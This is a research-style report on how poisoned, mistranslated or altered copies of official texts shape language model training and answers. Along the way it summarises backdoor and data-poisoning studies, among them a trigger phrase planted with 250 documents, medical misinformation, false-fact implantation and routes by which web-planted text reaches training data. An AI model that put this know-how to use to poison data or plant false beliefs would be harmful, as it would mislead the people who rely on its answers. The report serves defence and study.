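The amount of false text needed to affect a model depends heavily on the effect being measured. Alber and colleagues (2025) added false medical information to a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (AHRQ PSNet, 2025), a US health agency's summary of their study. NYU Langone, a New York medical center, reports that replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

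*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) describes how Alber and colleagues had clinicians review the models' passages without knowing which model had written each one. This test is more realistic than a mathematics problem and more relevant to health notices. But a model that writes harmful passages on a medical topic doesn't necessarily give one specific false answer consistently. A tiny percentage can also be a lot of text. For Olmo 3's final 5.9 trillion tokens, 0.001% is 59 million tokens, far more than the copies of most notices would contain.

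Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, studied how the number of copies and the size of the corpus together affect memorization. They added book passages, biographies and test questions to training text, repeating each up to 256 times, and trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. With the same number of copies, models trained on the larger corpus generally memorized the added text less well. The 8-billion-parameter models needed fewer copies to memorize it.

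Timing also mattered. When the added text appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten it. When the text appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when copies were spread throughout training. A false notice may therefore have more influence if the model trains on it near the end.

Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive text in a larger corpus, but this would not necessarily help with a false deadline. If the extra pages concern other subjects, they dilute the official notice as much as they dilute the altered copies. The model may then memorize both versions less well and be no more likely to give the correct deadline.

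*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the Hubble result. Its models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. In every case, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

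One difference is that Souly and colleagues gave their larger models more data, and a larger model needs fewer copies. This can't be the full explanation, because they also trained two of the smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data and got similar results. Their task was probably also easier, because ordinary text contained no examples of what should follow the trigger phrase, so nothing in the corpus contradicted the 250 documents. A false appeal deadline has to compete with the official one and with the many other notices that use "within".

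*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that making a model accept a false fact through further training typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and that less plausible facts needed more. That is 8 to 40 times the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. These figures come from adding text to an already trained model, so they don't give a threshold for copies in an ordinary web crawl, but they do show why 250 is a poor estimate of how many mistranslated notices would change a model's answer.

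Copies can also affect a model only if they end up in its training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate how much text planted on public web pages survives crawling and filtering. The researchers conclude that comment sections and other discussion areas are a possible route into training data.

### When a model gives one answer and acts on another

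A model can give a false answer when asked directly but not use it consistently. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on several false facts, such as that Berlin is the capital of France, using 1,000 statements of each. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital to the true one 95.8% to 100% of the time.

Tian and Rizoiu then had the models play a game with eight cards, each naming a city. A model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and a fixed rule used its answers to choose a card. The rule chose the false capital only 2.7% to 21.3% of the time, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than for models trained on true statements. It also chose other wrong cities more often, so the false facts had damaged more than one answer.

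Correcting a model can have the opposite problem. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on false capitals instead of the true ones, then corrected it by training it on the true ones. It preferred the true capital at least 96% of the time when asked directly, but it chose the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than guessing. Models that had never trained on the false statements chose the right card in 88.4% of games after the same correction. When the earlier training text had included both true and false statements, as a web crawl with altered copies would, the corrected models did so in 82.7%. The severe damage may therefore occur only when the true statements are missing from the earlier training text.

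Tian and Rizoiu also tested a real distortion of official information. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police in New South Wales reported that 183 people faced legal action, including 24 charged with allegedly lighting fires deliberately. Facebook users turned this into more than 180 arrests for arson. Although people made the change, the result is similar to a machine-altered copy with the wrong number and legal term.

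Fifteen of the 36 answers from models trained on the posts included the claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 from models trained on corrected posts and 1 of 36 from models trained on unrelated text. Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183. Some of the others gave different numbers, such as 13 or 18.

Tian and Rizoiu tested the effects of the number and the wording separately by writing passages that changed only one of them. When the passages gave the correct number, 24, but used the false phrase "arrests for arson", 58.3% of answers contained false claims of arrests. No answers contained such claims when the passages had the wrong number but the correct legal wording, although 41.7% repeated the wrong number. The test covered only one news event and one family of models, but it suggests that checking only for the number 30 when testing the appeal rule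 could miss a false instruction to wait.

### Edited evidence at the time of reading

A November 2026 study suggests that edits are also worse than missing or irrelevant text when a model reads a document to answer a question, rather than training on it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) gave two small models claims that fact-checkers had already rejected, along with fact-checking articles as evidence. Shah damaged some of the articles by deleting sentences, replacing sentences with unrelated ones, or changing details in the sentences most relevant to the claim.

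With the original articles in English, Llama 3.1 8B correctly rejected 80% of the claims. That fell to 22.1% after Shah changed details in 40% of the relevant sentences, whereas deleting the same share of relevant sentences lowered it only to 55.8%. Changing details in 70% of the relevant sentences lowered it to 16.8%. In German, the same model scored 70.5% with the original articles, 66.8% when unrelated sentences replaced 40% of the text, and 30.5% when 40% of the relevant sentences contained changed details.

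These figures may overstate how badly the models reasoned. Shah instructed the models to base their verdicts on the evidence, and an edited article may support a false claim. Similarly, a chatbot that retrieves only a mistranslated appeal notice can read it perfectly and still give the wrong deadline.

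## Whether a model can learn which sources to trust

Unlike the false solutions in Krestnikov's experiments, an altered copy on the web often looks different from the true version and usually has a different address. A model could use either difference to learn more from one version than from the other. Saying that a model trusts a source means only that the model gives more probability to what texts from that source state.

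### Clues in the wording

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained models on biographies that contradicted each other. They invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting versions of each person's birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. One version appeared in five texts of one kind, such as newspaper reports, and the other in five texts of another kind, such as passages from novels. After further training Llama 2 7B on these texts, they compared the probabilities it gave to short statements of each version. The table shows how often the model gave the higher probability to the version from the first kind of text, so 50% means no preference.

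| Comparison | All details | Birth date | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good spelling against poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% | 54.0% |
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% | 80.1% | 55.0% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% | 77.6% | 52.5% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% | 75.5% | 60.2% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.3% |

A match in style between the training text and the test does not fully explain the preference for formal text. When Li and colleagues rewrote the test statements in the style of a novel, the newspaper version still won 64.8% of the time. Two Chinese models also preferred good spelling, each in 58.8% of comparisons. Pythia 6.9B strongly preferred newspapers to social media (77.3%) but barely preferred good spelling (53.3%). Larger Pythia models preferred newspapers more strongly than smaller ones did.

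Poor spelling is a kind of visible damage, so a model may partly discount a garbled copy that contradicts the official text. But a wrong synonym such as "allure" is not a misspelling, and nobody seems to have run this test on spun text. The discount is also small, since with equal numbers of texts on each side, the model still favored the badly spelled version in two in five comparisons.

A model that relies on clues such as casino keywords to tell which sources to trust would probably not trust a fluent mistranslation any less. It could even favor the mistranslation's false deadline over the correct deadline in a copy damaged by those keywords.

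Developers normally remove web addresses and other information about a document's origin before training. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well models judge the sources they read, points out that models must therefore learn to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style.

### How agreement creates trust

Li and colleagues attribute these preferences to how often each kind of text agrees with the rest of the training data. A model learns which kinds agree more often and favors them when two texts conflict.

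One experiment tested this with two groups of invented newspapers that gave conflicting biographies of the same people. Each of these biographies began with "According to" and a newspaper's name. For some people, the training text also included biographies that named no newspaper, and most of these supported group A's version. For other people, it had just one biography from each group and nothing to settle the conflict. The model came to favor group A's version for these people too.

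The preference score stayed near 50% when the unnamed biographies supported both groups equally, and rose as the support became more lopsided. The method also worked when the two groups were issues of a single publication numbered below and above 1,000, so the model didn't need a distinctive name to tell the groups apart.

Li and colleagues also removed Llama 2's existing preference for newspapers over novels. The preference disappeared when both styles had equal support, and the model favored the novels when nine out of ten supporting biographies agreed with them.

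These experiments used invented text and further training, so they don't establish that models acquire their original preferences in the same way. The preference for a newspaper group also took about ten passes through the text to reach full strength, while a model may train on most web pages only once.

If the explanation is right, a source gains trust by agreeing with other texts, whether or not they are true. A government site would gain trust when news reports and legal guides repeat its rules accurately. But Chinese newspapers that print the same government script also agree with one another, so a model could learn to trust them too. If one translation program made the same mistake in thousands of notices, the official sites could seem unreliable.

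### Junk text and a label on the useful text

Text that contradicts nothing can still reduce what a model learns. Allen-Zhu and Li measured this with invented biographies in a 2024 paper on how much knowledge models can store. They counted knowledge in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Their models stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit per parameter when it appeared 100 times.

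They then made the useful biographies one eighth of the training tokens. The rest were junk biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, so large that each person appeared less than once on average. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, so training took eight times as long. In some runs, they also put a special token at the start of every useful biography.

The table gives the amount of useful knowledge stored, as a share of what the same model stored from 100 appearances without junk.

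| Appearances of each useful fact | With junk, no label | With junk, useful text labeled |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 50% |
| 300 | 33% | 100% |
| 600 | 67% | Not reported |
| 1,000 | 77% | Not reported |

A model with 100 million parameters that sees each fact 100 times stores about 100 million bits without junk, 5 million with junk, and 50 million with junk when a special token labels the useful text. The model could learn what the token marked only from the biographies, because the facts after the token recurred and the others didn't. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a domain name such as wikipedia.org could serve as the label on real pages.

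The harm depended on how varied the junk was. When the junk repeated details about only 1,000 people, the model learned the useful facts as well as it did without junk. Hundreds of spun copies of one law probably resemble this harmless kind, since they repeat a few facts in different words. Garbled translations of thousands of different documents are closer to the varied, harmful kind, although they also contain some useful facts.

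None of the junk contradicted the useful biographies, so the result doesn't show whether a label would help a model choose between two deadlines.

### Learning from reliability tags

Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether tagging statements affects which ones a model accepts. They gave famous people random aliases and trained Pythia 2.8B on statements such as "xyz Cleopatra", meaning that xyz is Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which served as tags. The training text also included questions and answers about the aliases, for example that xyz was a queen. Statements with one tag always matched these answers, and statements with the other tag never did.

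In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on statements about new aliases, this time without questions and answers. The new statements were all true, whichever tag they had. Yet the model later answered questions about a new alias better when the statement about it had the tag that had been reliable before. It had learned to take more from text with that tag, even on subjects where it had no other evidence.

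The difference was small but statistically clear. It first became noticeable in models with one billion parameters and grew with model size, but it shrank with larger batches, which builders of large models use.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also made the tags less reliable. When a tag was right only half the time, the model ignored it. When the reliable tag was right for 95% of people, the model learned more from false statements with that tag than from true statements with the unreliable one. A label that is nearly always right can therefore make a model learn more from the few false statements that carry it.

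However, on direct questions about who an alias referred to, the model did better with a third tag it had never seen than with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues have no explanation for this, though the reliable tag did better when they trained on everything in a single stage. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models discount a source with a bad record than that they favor one with a good record over an unknown one.

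### Web addresses in front of documents

Crawled pages already come with a possible label, because the crawler records each page's address. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the site's domain before every document, as in "URL: en.wikipedia.org". If *c* is the label, the training loss becomes

L = −[log p(x₁ | c) + log p(x₂ | c, x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

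This is the usual formula, except that the model can use the label in every prediction. The sum leaves out the label's tokens, so the model does not learn to predict the address.

People rarely type a web address before a question, so a model also has to work without one. Gao and colleagues trained on labeled text for the first 90% of training and unlabeled text for the last 10%. When they kept the labels to the end, the model's average score on unlabeled questions was 50.3, compared with 55.7 for a model trained without labels.

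A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with the unlabeled final phase averaged 56.7 on ten tests after 160 billion tokens, while an ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to get the same score. Models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters all improved, although Gao and colleagues trained each version only once.

Meaningless labels worked just as well. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string, the average was again 56.7, so the benefit seems to come from showing the model which documents belong together. Using only the ending of the domain, such as "org", gave an average of 56.2, so a label that only marked government sites might be too broad.

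Labeling only the largest 0.2% of sites gave 56.4, so labels on smaller sites also helped. This is encouraging for small sites such as a town's, but 20 pages give the model little evidence of how reliable a site is.

Adding a web address to the question can also change the model's accuracy. On a test of common-sense questions, the labeled model got 54.7% right with no address, 60.9% with the trivia site factmonster.com, and 53.6% with the anonymous forum boards.4chan.org.

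Labels could also help when two official texts differ and both are right. *MAPLE* (2026) trained models with 500 million to 3 billion parameters on news articles and kept the articles' web addresses. The models became better at adapting their answers to a stated location, and the web address alone provided most of the geographic information. Two towns with different appeal deadlines present a similar problem, because the model has to connect each deadline with the right town.

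### When labels help

Later studies found gains in some conditions but not in others. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. When each test question followed five worked examples, a model trained with full web addresses did as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model did after 100 billion. Without the examples, the advantage nearly disappeared. They also tried Gao and colleagues' two-stage method and found no gain, perhaps because they used different data, models and testing software.

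*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on artificial languages. The researchers generated strings of symbols from 32 possible grammars and put labels identifying the grammar before half of the training strings. They then gave the models the start of a new, unlabeled string and checked whether the models could complete it grammatically.

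| Length of the prompt | Trained without labels | Trained with full labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 symbols | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| 10 symbols | 83.4% | 74.0% |
| 25 symbols | 81.6% | 83.0% |
| 50 symbols | 83.4% | 82.4% |

A model that can read the grammar from a label gets less practice at working it out from the text. It then fails when a short prompt gives it little evidence. Models trained with only some of the labels did slightly better than the unlabeled model on long prompts, but those with three of the five labels also failed on the shortest prompts. Labels may therefore help least with the questions people actually ask, such as "How long do I have to appeal?", which is short and names no source. However, the real words in even a short question give a model far more information than five arbitrary symbols do.

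Detailed labels work better than broad ones. In *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a quality score helped when it was given in tenths but not when it was rounded to a whole number. Combining the detailed score with the page's web address sped up early training, but the finished model was no better than one trained without labels. The paper also notes that the end of an address often summarizes the page, which makes the text easier to predict. A lower training loss therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned anything about the source.

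In *KoCo*, Li, Cai and Shen (2026) replaced the address with a description of the type of source, the type of content, and how long the information is likely to stay valid. A page might be labelled "Government", "Reference" and "Long-term". A small language model chose the labels from the page's address and text. They tested the method mainly by training Gao and colleagues' 1.6-billion-parameter model on another 8 billion tokens.

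The table shows the average scores from these studies. The tests differ, so only the two scores in each row are comparable.

| Study | Label | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Domain | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, five examples | Full address | 46.7 | 47.8 |
| *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, no examples | Full address | 46.7 | 46.9 |
| *Beyond URLs* | Quality score in tenths | 46.7 | 47.3 |
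| *KoCo* | Source, content and stability | 51.6 | 53.5 |

Leaving out the description of the source lowered the average by only 0.05 points, so the description can't account for most of the gain in the last row.

*KoCo* also reports results on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The model scored 36.6 with no label in the prompt, 34.8 when the label described a short-lived opinion on x.com, and 40.4 when it described a long-lasting official FAQ. This is some of the best evidence that a label can make answers more truthful. But the labels differed in content type and stability as well as source, so the improvement may not come from the source.

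### Labeling, repeating and excluding

A builder who knows where each document came from can also repeat documents from good sources or exclude those from bad ones. If L_d is the loss on document *d* and w_d is the number of times the document appears in training, the total loss is

L_total = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_D L_D

Excluding a document sets its weight to 0, and repeating it raises the weight above 1. Labeling a document doesn't change its weight but gives the model extra information for its predictions.

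Suppose the official page says to appeal within 30 days, and four translated pages say to appeal 30 days after the notice. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the official rule a probability of 20%. If the model's builder included the official page seven times, the most that the Olmo team repeated any web text, the probability would rise to 7/11, or 64%. Excluding the four translations would raise it to 100%.

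Labeling the pages would still leave one correct page for every four wrong ones. The labels could help if the model had learned from other subjects to favor the official site, or if the user put the site's address in the question. With Gao and colleagues' method, the last tenth of training would also use unlabeled text, in the same ratio. The Hubble experiments suggest that text from this stage may have more influence than earlier text.

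On general benchmarks, labeling documents worked better than one way of excluding them. Gao and colleagues' model scored 56.7 with labels and 56.0 when they instead kept only the 70% of documents that a quality classifier rated highest. In *KoCo*, the model scored 53.5 with labels and 52.4 with a similar selection. *KoCo* argues that weak text is often useful once a label identifies what kind of text it is.

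That argument suits forum posts and opinions better than false copies of laws. A model can learn informal English from a forum post without accepting its claims, but it can learn little from a mistranslated deadline that it couldn't learn from the official notice. For an official text, changing the weights seems safer because it affects the answer even when no source is named in the question.

Repeating a text would probably work better with several accurate rewordings than with identical copies. To weight pages, the builder also has to work out which one is the original. Excluding a whole site also removes its accurate pages, which may exist nowhere else.

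### Misleading addresses

A domain label is the same for every page on a site, so on Google Patents, original English patents and machine translations of foreign ones get the same label. The full address includes the patent number, which starts with a code for the issuing office, so a model could use it to learn to treat Japanese patents differently from American ones. That would help it account for translation errors in Japanese patents as a group, but not distinguish a good translation from a bad one.

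Altered text can also appear on respectable domains. The casino pages that hackers added to government sites would get the same domain label as genuine notices, and so would an official notice that a hacker had inserted keywords into. If a health department's translation plug-in stored faulty translations as separate pages, those would get the department's label too.

A faithful copy of a law may also be on an obscure site that a model has learned to distrust. Labeling or blocking documents based on a list of known sites has a similar weakness. It would have missed most of the documents that matched Chinese state-coordinated news, because they were on other sites.

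Labels based on a page's content avoid some of these problems but create others. The model that assigned the *KoCo* labels matched larger models on 82% of source labels and 76% of stability labels. It uses the page's text as well as its address, so a mistranslated law on a private site might be labeled "Government" because it looks like a law. Someone who wanted to plant a false notice could imitate official style to get the same label.

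### Official pages that are wrong

An official source can also publish an error. Virginia's health department had a misleading Spanish translation on its own website. Repeating such a page in the training data would give the error more weight, and excluding other sources would remove the news reports that pointed it out. If a label marking official sources worked as well as the tag for reliable text in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the model might learn more from the official error than from a correct statement on a distrusted site.

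Old laws create a similar problem even when no one has made a mistake. A parliament may keep both the original and the amended version of a law on its website, and a domain label doesn't show which is in force. The *KoCo* stability label describes how long a kind of information usually lasts, so both versions would probably get the same stability label. To distinguish them, a builder would need to add each version's date or legal status.

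### False beliefs and benchmark scores

Most studies of source labels measure average scores on general tests, not whether a model believes a particular false claim.

*Believe It or Not* measured belief more directly, and its results are less encouraging. The researchers implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually with 40,000 generated documents for each fact. They also rewrote the documents in versions where the people and institutions were famous, invented or absent. These changes had no clear effect on how strongly the model believed the facts. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, which fits the preference for formal text, but the change also made the documents more generic.

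They next added a warning to the top of every document, stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. For plausible facts, the warning had little or no effect, even when a longer version identified which parts were false. It weakened belief only in blatantly false claims, such as a new law of gravity. The models easily detected the warnings when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, but did not use that information in training.

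This seems to conflict with the experiment on reliability tags, where a meaningless string changed what the model learned. The difference may be that the training text contained many cases in which statements with one tag matched the answers and statements with the other did not. It gave no such evidence about the warnings, because every document that carried one supported the same false fact. If so, a written warning on an altered copy would do little, while a web address could help if the model had trained on many other pages from that site. Nobody seems to have tested this.

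Source names affect how models answer questions from conflicting documents. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that 13 models followed a consistent ranking of sources, but that repeating a claim from low-credibility sources could overturn that ranking. The models were reading these documents, not training on them, so the result doesn't show what they would learn from a crawl. It suggests, though, that many copies can outweigh a good source even when the model can see where each document came from.

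A researcher could test the remedy on official texts by training two models on the same mixture of correct notices and fluent false copies, with web addresses in front of the documents for only one model. Both models would then answer plain questions about the deadlines, with no address in the prompt. Giving some of the false copies official addresses would show how many errors can appear under a trusted address before the label does more harm than good. Gao and colleagues have published their models, data and code, so a first version of the test could train their models further on invented notices.

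## Finding the original among its copies

Before a builder can label or repeat the official version of a text, somebody has to identify it. Deduplication doesn't do this, because it keeps a copy at random or by crawl date. Scholars who edit ancient books have long faced a harder form of this problem, since the original is usually lost and every surviving manuscript contains mistakes.

### Shared errors reveal copying

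The scholars mainly look for mistakes that manuscripts share. Two scribes can copy the same word correctly from different books, so a shared correct word is weak evidence of a connection. If two manuscripts contain the same unusual mistake, one probably descends from the other, or both descend from a lost manuscript that contained it.

Paolo Chiesa explains the method in Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020), using a satire by Seneca that survives in three main manuscripts. The oldest has the garbled "missurus fratrae sonante" in place of "missurus erat resonante". The two later manuscripts have the correct phrase, so they can't descend from the oldest. But they share other mistakes, so they are related to each other, and an editor shouldn't count their agreement as two separate pieces of evidence.

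Chiesa warns against simply following the majority of manuscripts or the oldest one. If most of the manuscripts descend from a single lost copy, together they carry no more weight than that copy. The oldest manuscript may also be less faithful than a later one whose scribe worked directly from an excellent early text.

Some shared mistakes don't prove that texts have a common source. Several scribes might independently skip the same name in a long list. A later scribe might also correct an obvious slip and so hide a real connection between copies. On the web, "vegetative electron microscopy" seems to have arisen twice, so two papers that contain it needn't have a common source. Two offices that use the same translation program can also publish the same wrong sentence without either copying the other.

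### The odds that one page copied another

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned the rule about shared errors into a calculation. They compared sources fact by fact, not word by word. Let ε be the chance that a source gets a fact wrong when working independently, *n* the number of equally likely wrong values, and *c* the share of its facts that a copier copies. For each fact, the chances are:

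| What two sources have | If independent | If one copies the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same true value | (1 − ε)² | c(1 − ε) + (1 − c)(1 − ε)² |
| The same false value | ε²/n | cε + (1 − c)ε²/n |

Suppose that sources get 20% of facts wrong, that each fact has ten possible wrong values, and that a copier copies 80% of its facts. Two independent sources then share a true value 64% of the time, compared with 76.8% if one copies the other, so a shared true value is only 1.2 times as likely under copying. Independent sources share a false value only 0.4% of the time, compared with 16.08% under copying, so a shared false value is 40.2 times as likely. A disagreement is only 0.2 times as likely under copying, so it is evidence against copying.

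The software combines the evidence by multiplying these ratios by the prior odds of copying. If one pair of sources in five involves copying, the prior odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. A single shared false value raises them to about 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. Ten shared true values with no disagreement raise them only to about 1.5 to 1, or 61%.

The figure of 40 depends on all wrong values being equally likely. If half of all wrong values were the same mistake, two independent sources would both make it 1% of the time, and the ratio would fall to about 8. Dong and colleagues give out-of-date values as an example of a common error and describe a version of the method that accounts for such errors.

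### Counting a hundred copies as one witness

The software then gives less weight to pages that probably copied. It counts the pages with the same answer one at a time. The first gets one vote. Each later page gets one vote multiplied by (1 − *c* × the probability of copying) once for each page already counted. If copying is certain between every pair and *c* is 0.8, the second page adds 0.2 votes, the third 0.04 and the fourth 0.008. A hundred such pages add up to 1.25 votes. The extra quarter of a vote allows for facts that a copier might have checked or supplied itself. If the copiers copied everything (*c* = 1), the hundred pages would count as exactly one vote.

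Suppose seven pages about the appeal each give the deadline and nine other details, such as the fee and the room number. Someone has checked those nine but not the deadline.

| Pages | Deadline | Mistakes in the other nine details | Simple votes | Votes after allowing for copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The court's page, a law firm's guide and a newspaper report | Within 30 days | None on the court's page, one in the guide, a different one in the newspaper | 3 | 2.7 |
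| Four directory sites | 30 days after | The same wrong fee and the same wrong room number on all four | 4 | 1.25 |

A simple majority vote gives the false deadline. Allowing for copying reverses the result, because the two shared mistakes make it over 99% likely that any two of the directory sites are connected. The correct deadline would still win, by 1.97 votes to 1.25, even without the court's page. The law firm and the newspaper may both have taken the deadline from the court, but their different mistakes suggest that neither copied the other. The details they agree on were therefore probably in the court's notice.

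Software usually has no checked details to start from. To detect copying, it needs to identify the false values, but identifying them depends on which sources copied. Dong and colleagues first estimate which sources copied and use that estimate to pick the most likely values. They then use those values to improve the estimate, repeating the process until the results stop changing.

The test used 24,364 listings from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about who had written a book. For 100 books whose covers could be checked, a simple majority vote among the shops gave the right authors 71% of the time. Allowing for copying raised this to 83%, and giving more weight to accurate shops as well raised it to 87%. The shops that others copied most were not especially reliable. A majority vote among ten of them was right only 58% of the time.

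In simulations with many copiers, giving more weight to sources that seemed accurate while ignoring copying did worse than a simple majority vote. Sources that copy the same errors agree with one another, so they look accurate.

Copiers can also fool the method by changing some of what they copy. In another simulation, 1,000 pages that copied everything from one source could not get the method to accept a single false value over 25 other sources. But four pages were enough when they copied an otherwise accurate source and replaced a fifth of its values with random ones, which made them look independent. Spinning software also adds random variation, but it often preserves facts such as fees and dates, so a builder should compare those as well as the wording.

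### Working out who copied whom

A mistake shared by two pages suggests copying, but it is equally likely whichever page came first. Dong and colleagues use accuracy as some evidence of which site copied the other. Suppose that two sites share 50 notices, which are 95% accurate. If one site's other notices are also 95% accurate and the other site's are only 60% accurate, the second site is probably the copier, because its shared notices are much more accurate than its others.

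Completeness can also help. A page that omits the paragraph on fees can't have supplied it to a page that includes it. A longer page isn't necessarily more complete, since injected casino keywords can make a copy longer than the original. An error on only one of the pages also suggests that the page with the error wasn't the other's source, as with the oldest Seneca manuscript, unless the copier could easily have corrected it.

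Links sometimes identify the source, as when a newspaper links to the court's notice. But the links in a spun article point to the spammer's customer, not the original text.

The date when a crawler first captured a page shows only that the page existed by then. If the crawler reaches a spammer's copy before it reaches the court's notice, the copy has the earlier date. An old law can also look new when a government site moves to a new address. First-crawl dates are most useful for ruling out a page as the original, for example when an archive captured the court's text years before the copier's site existed.

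### Signs that a page is the official one

*The Canonical Link Relation* (Ohye and Kupke, 2012) describes a tag that website owners can add to a page's code to give the address of the version they prefer. The preferred version must contain everything on the tagged page, and it may be on another domain. Search engines can then index only the preferred version and credit it with links to the others.

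A canonical tag is most informative when it points to another organization's site, because the tagged page's owner is giving up search traffic to that site. A spammer has no reason to do this and can declare the altered copy canonical instead. Many tags only link duplicate addresses within one site and don't show who issued the text. Ohye and Kupke also warn that someone who breaks into a site can use the tag to name their own page as the preferred version. If the court's page pointed to a casino, a builder who followed the tags automatically would discard the court's text.

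The tag is in the page's code, which extraction programs normally throw away, so a builder has to save it before that step.

An official domain is stronger evidence, although hackers and faulty translation plug-ins can alter official sites too. The domain also has to belong to the office that issued the text. A town's website is the original source for the town's fees, but any national law it quotes is a copy.

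Digital signatures provide the strongest proof that nobody has changed a file. The publisher computes a hash of the file and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and changing one letter of the file makes the check fail. The US Government Publishing Office signs PDFs on its GovInfo website this way.

But a signature protects only a particular file, not copies of its text. A perfect copy of a law on an ordinary web page has no signature, and neither does a copy with the wrong deadline. Converting a signed PDF to plain text for training also removes the signature, so the builder has to check it before converting the file and record the result. Even a valid signature doesn't show that the law is still in force, or that the office made no mistake before signing.

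In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) at Google tried judging websites by the accuracy of their facts. They used software to extract 2.8 billion simple facts from the web, such as a person's nationality. They then estimated which facts were true and how accurate each source was, using each estimate to improve the other, and scored 119 million pages. They modeled extraction errors separately so that a site would not lose credit because the software had misread it.

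The accuracy scores were almost unrelated to PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on links. Of 100 high-scoring sites the researchers checked by hand, 85 were trustworthy, but only 20 of those had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fourteen of 15 popular gossip sites were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. Scoring sites by accuracy could help a small town's accurate website that few other sites link to.

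Judging sites by the accuracy of their facts would not reliably identify the original, because a site that copies accurate facts looks as accurate as its source. *Knowledge-Based Trust* acknowledges that detecting such copying across billions of sources needed more work. Comparing 877 bookshops in pairs takes about 385,000 comparisons, while the 5.6 million websites in the Google study would need about 16 trillion. Software that reduced each page to "appeal deadline: 30 days" would also fail to distinguish the official sentence from the mistranslation.

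### Translations and amended laws

A translation may share no words with the original, but fees, dates, form numbers and telephone numbers usually survive. If a Spanish page and an English page both give the same wrong fee, they are probably connected. These details can identify a translated copy, but someone who knows both languages, or another model, still has to compare the sentences to check whether a word like "within" was translated correctly. If two offices got the same mistake from one translation program, it is still sensible to count them as one source, because their agreement has a single cause.

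Some texts have no single original language. The English and French versions of a Canadian federal law are equally authoritative, so a dataset builder shouldn't discard either as a copy of the other.

Copy detection assumes that each fact has one true value, but amended laws don't fit that assumption. Suppose the appeal deadline was 21 days until the end of 2024 and has been 30 days since. A page from 2023 that says 21 days may be a faithful copy of the law at that time. Copy detection would treat the old deadline as an error and would treat two pages that give it as probable copies of each other, even if both had taken the text directly from the parliament's site. Dong and colleagues limited their method to facts that rarely change. One solution is to include the date in the question, so that "the deadline for notices issued in 2023" and "the deadline for notices issued in 2026" each have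 one right answer.

Amending laws often provide the necessary dates, since they state what they replace and when they take effect. Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, tested whether models can use this information. They asked nine models 3,050 questions about 644 Bangladeshi customs documents issued between 1969 and 2025. The best model averaged 68.5%, even with the relevant official documents in the prompt.

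On questions that required choosing the version in force on a given date, no model scored above 75.3%. When the prompt also included a misleading passage based on the wrong version, none scored above 27.6%. These models were reading the documents in their prompts rather than learning from them in training, and newer models may do better. Still, the results suggest that builders shouldn't include several versions of a law in the training text and rely on the model to tell them apart.

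### When the original is missing from the crawl

Many official texts are PDFs, and Common Crawl keeps only the beginning of a large file. The limit was 1 MiB, about a million bytes, until March 2025, when it rose to 5 MiB. Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, measured the loss in 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl for which the complete files were also available. The old limit had truncated 23% of the files, but those files contained 63% of the text.

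Losing the end of a PDF often makes the whole file unreadable, because programs may need information stored there to find the pages. One program that Foppiano tested failed to open 97% of the cut files and recovered 1.4% of the text. Another opened nearly all of them but found no text in 72%, and recovered 11.4% of the text. This left more than half of all the text in the collection unrecovered. The current limit would still cut 6% of these files, which contain 30% of the text.

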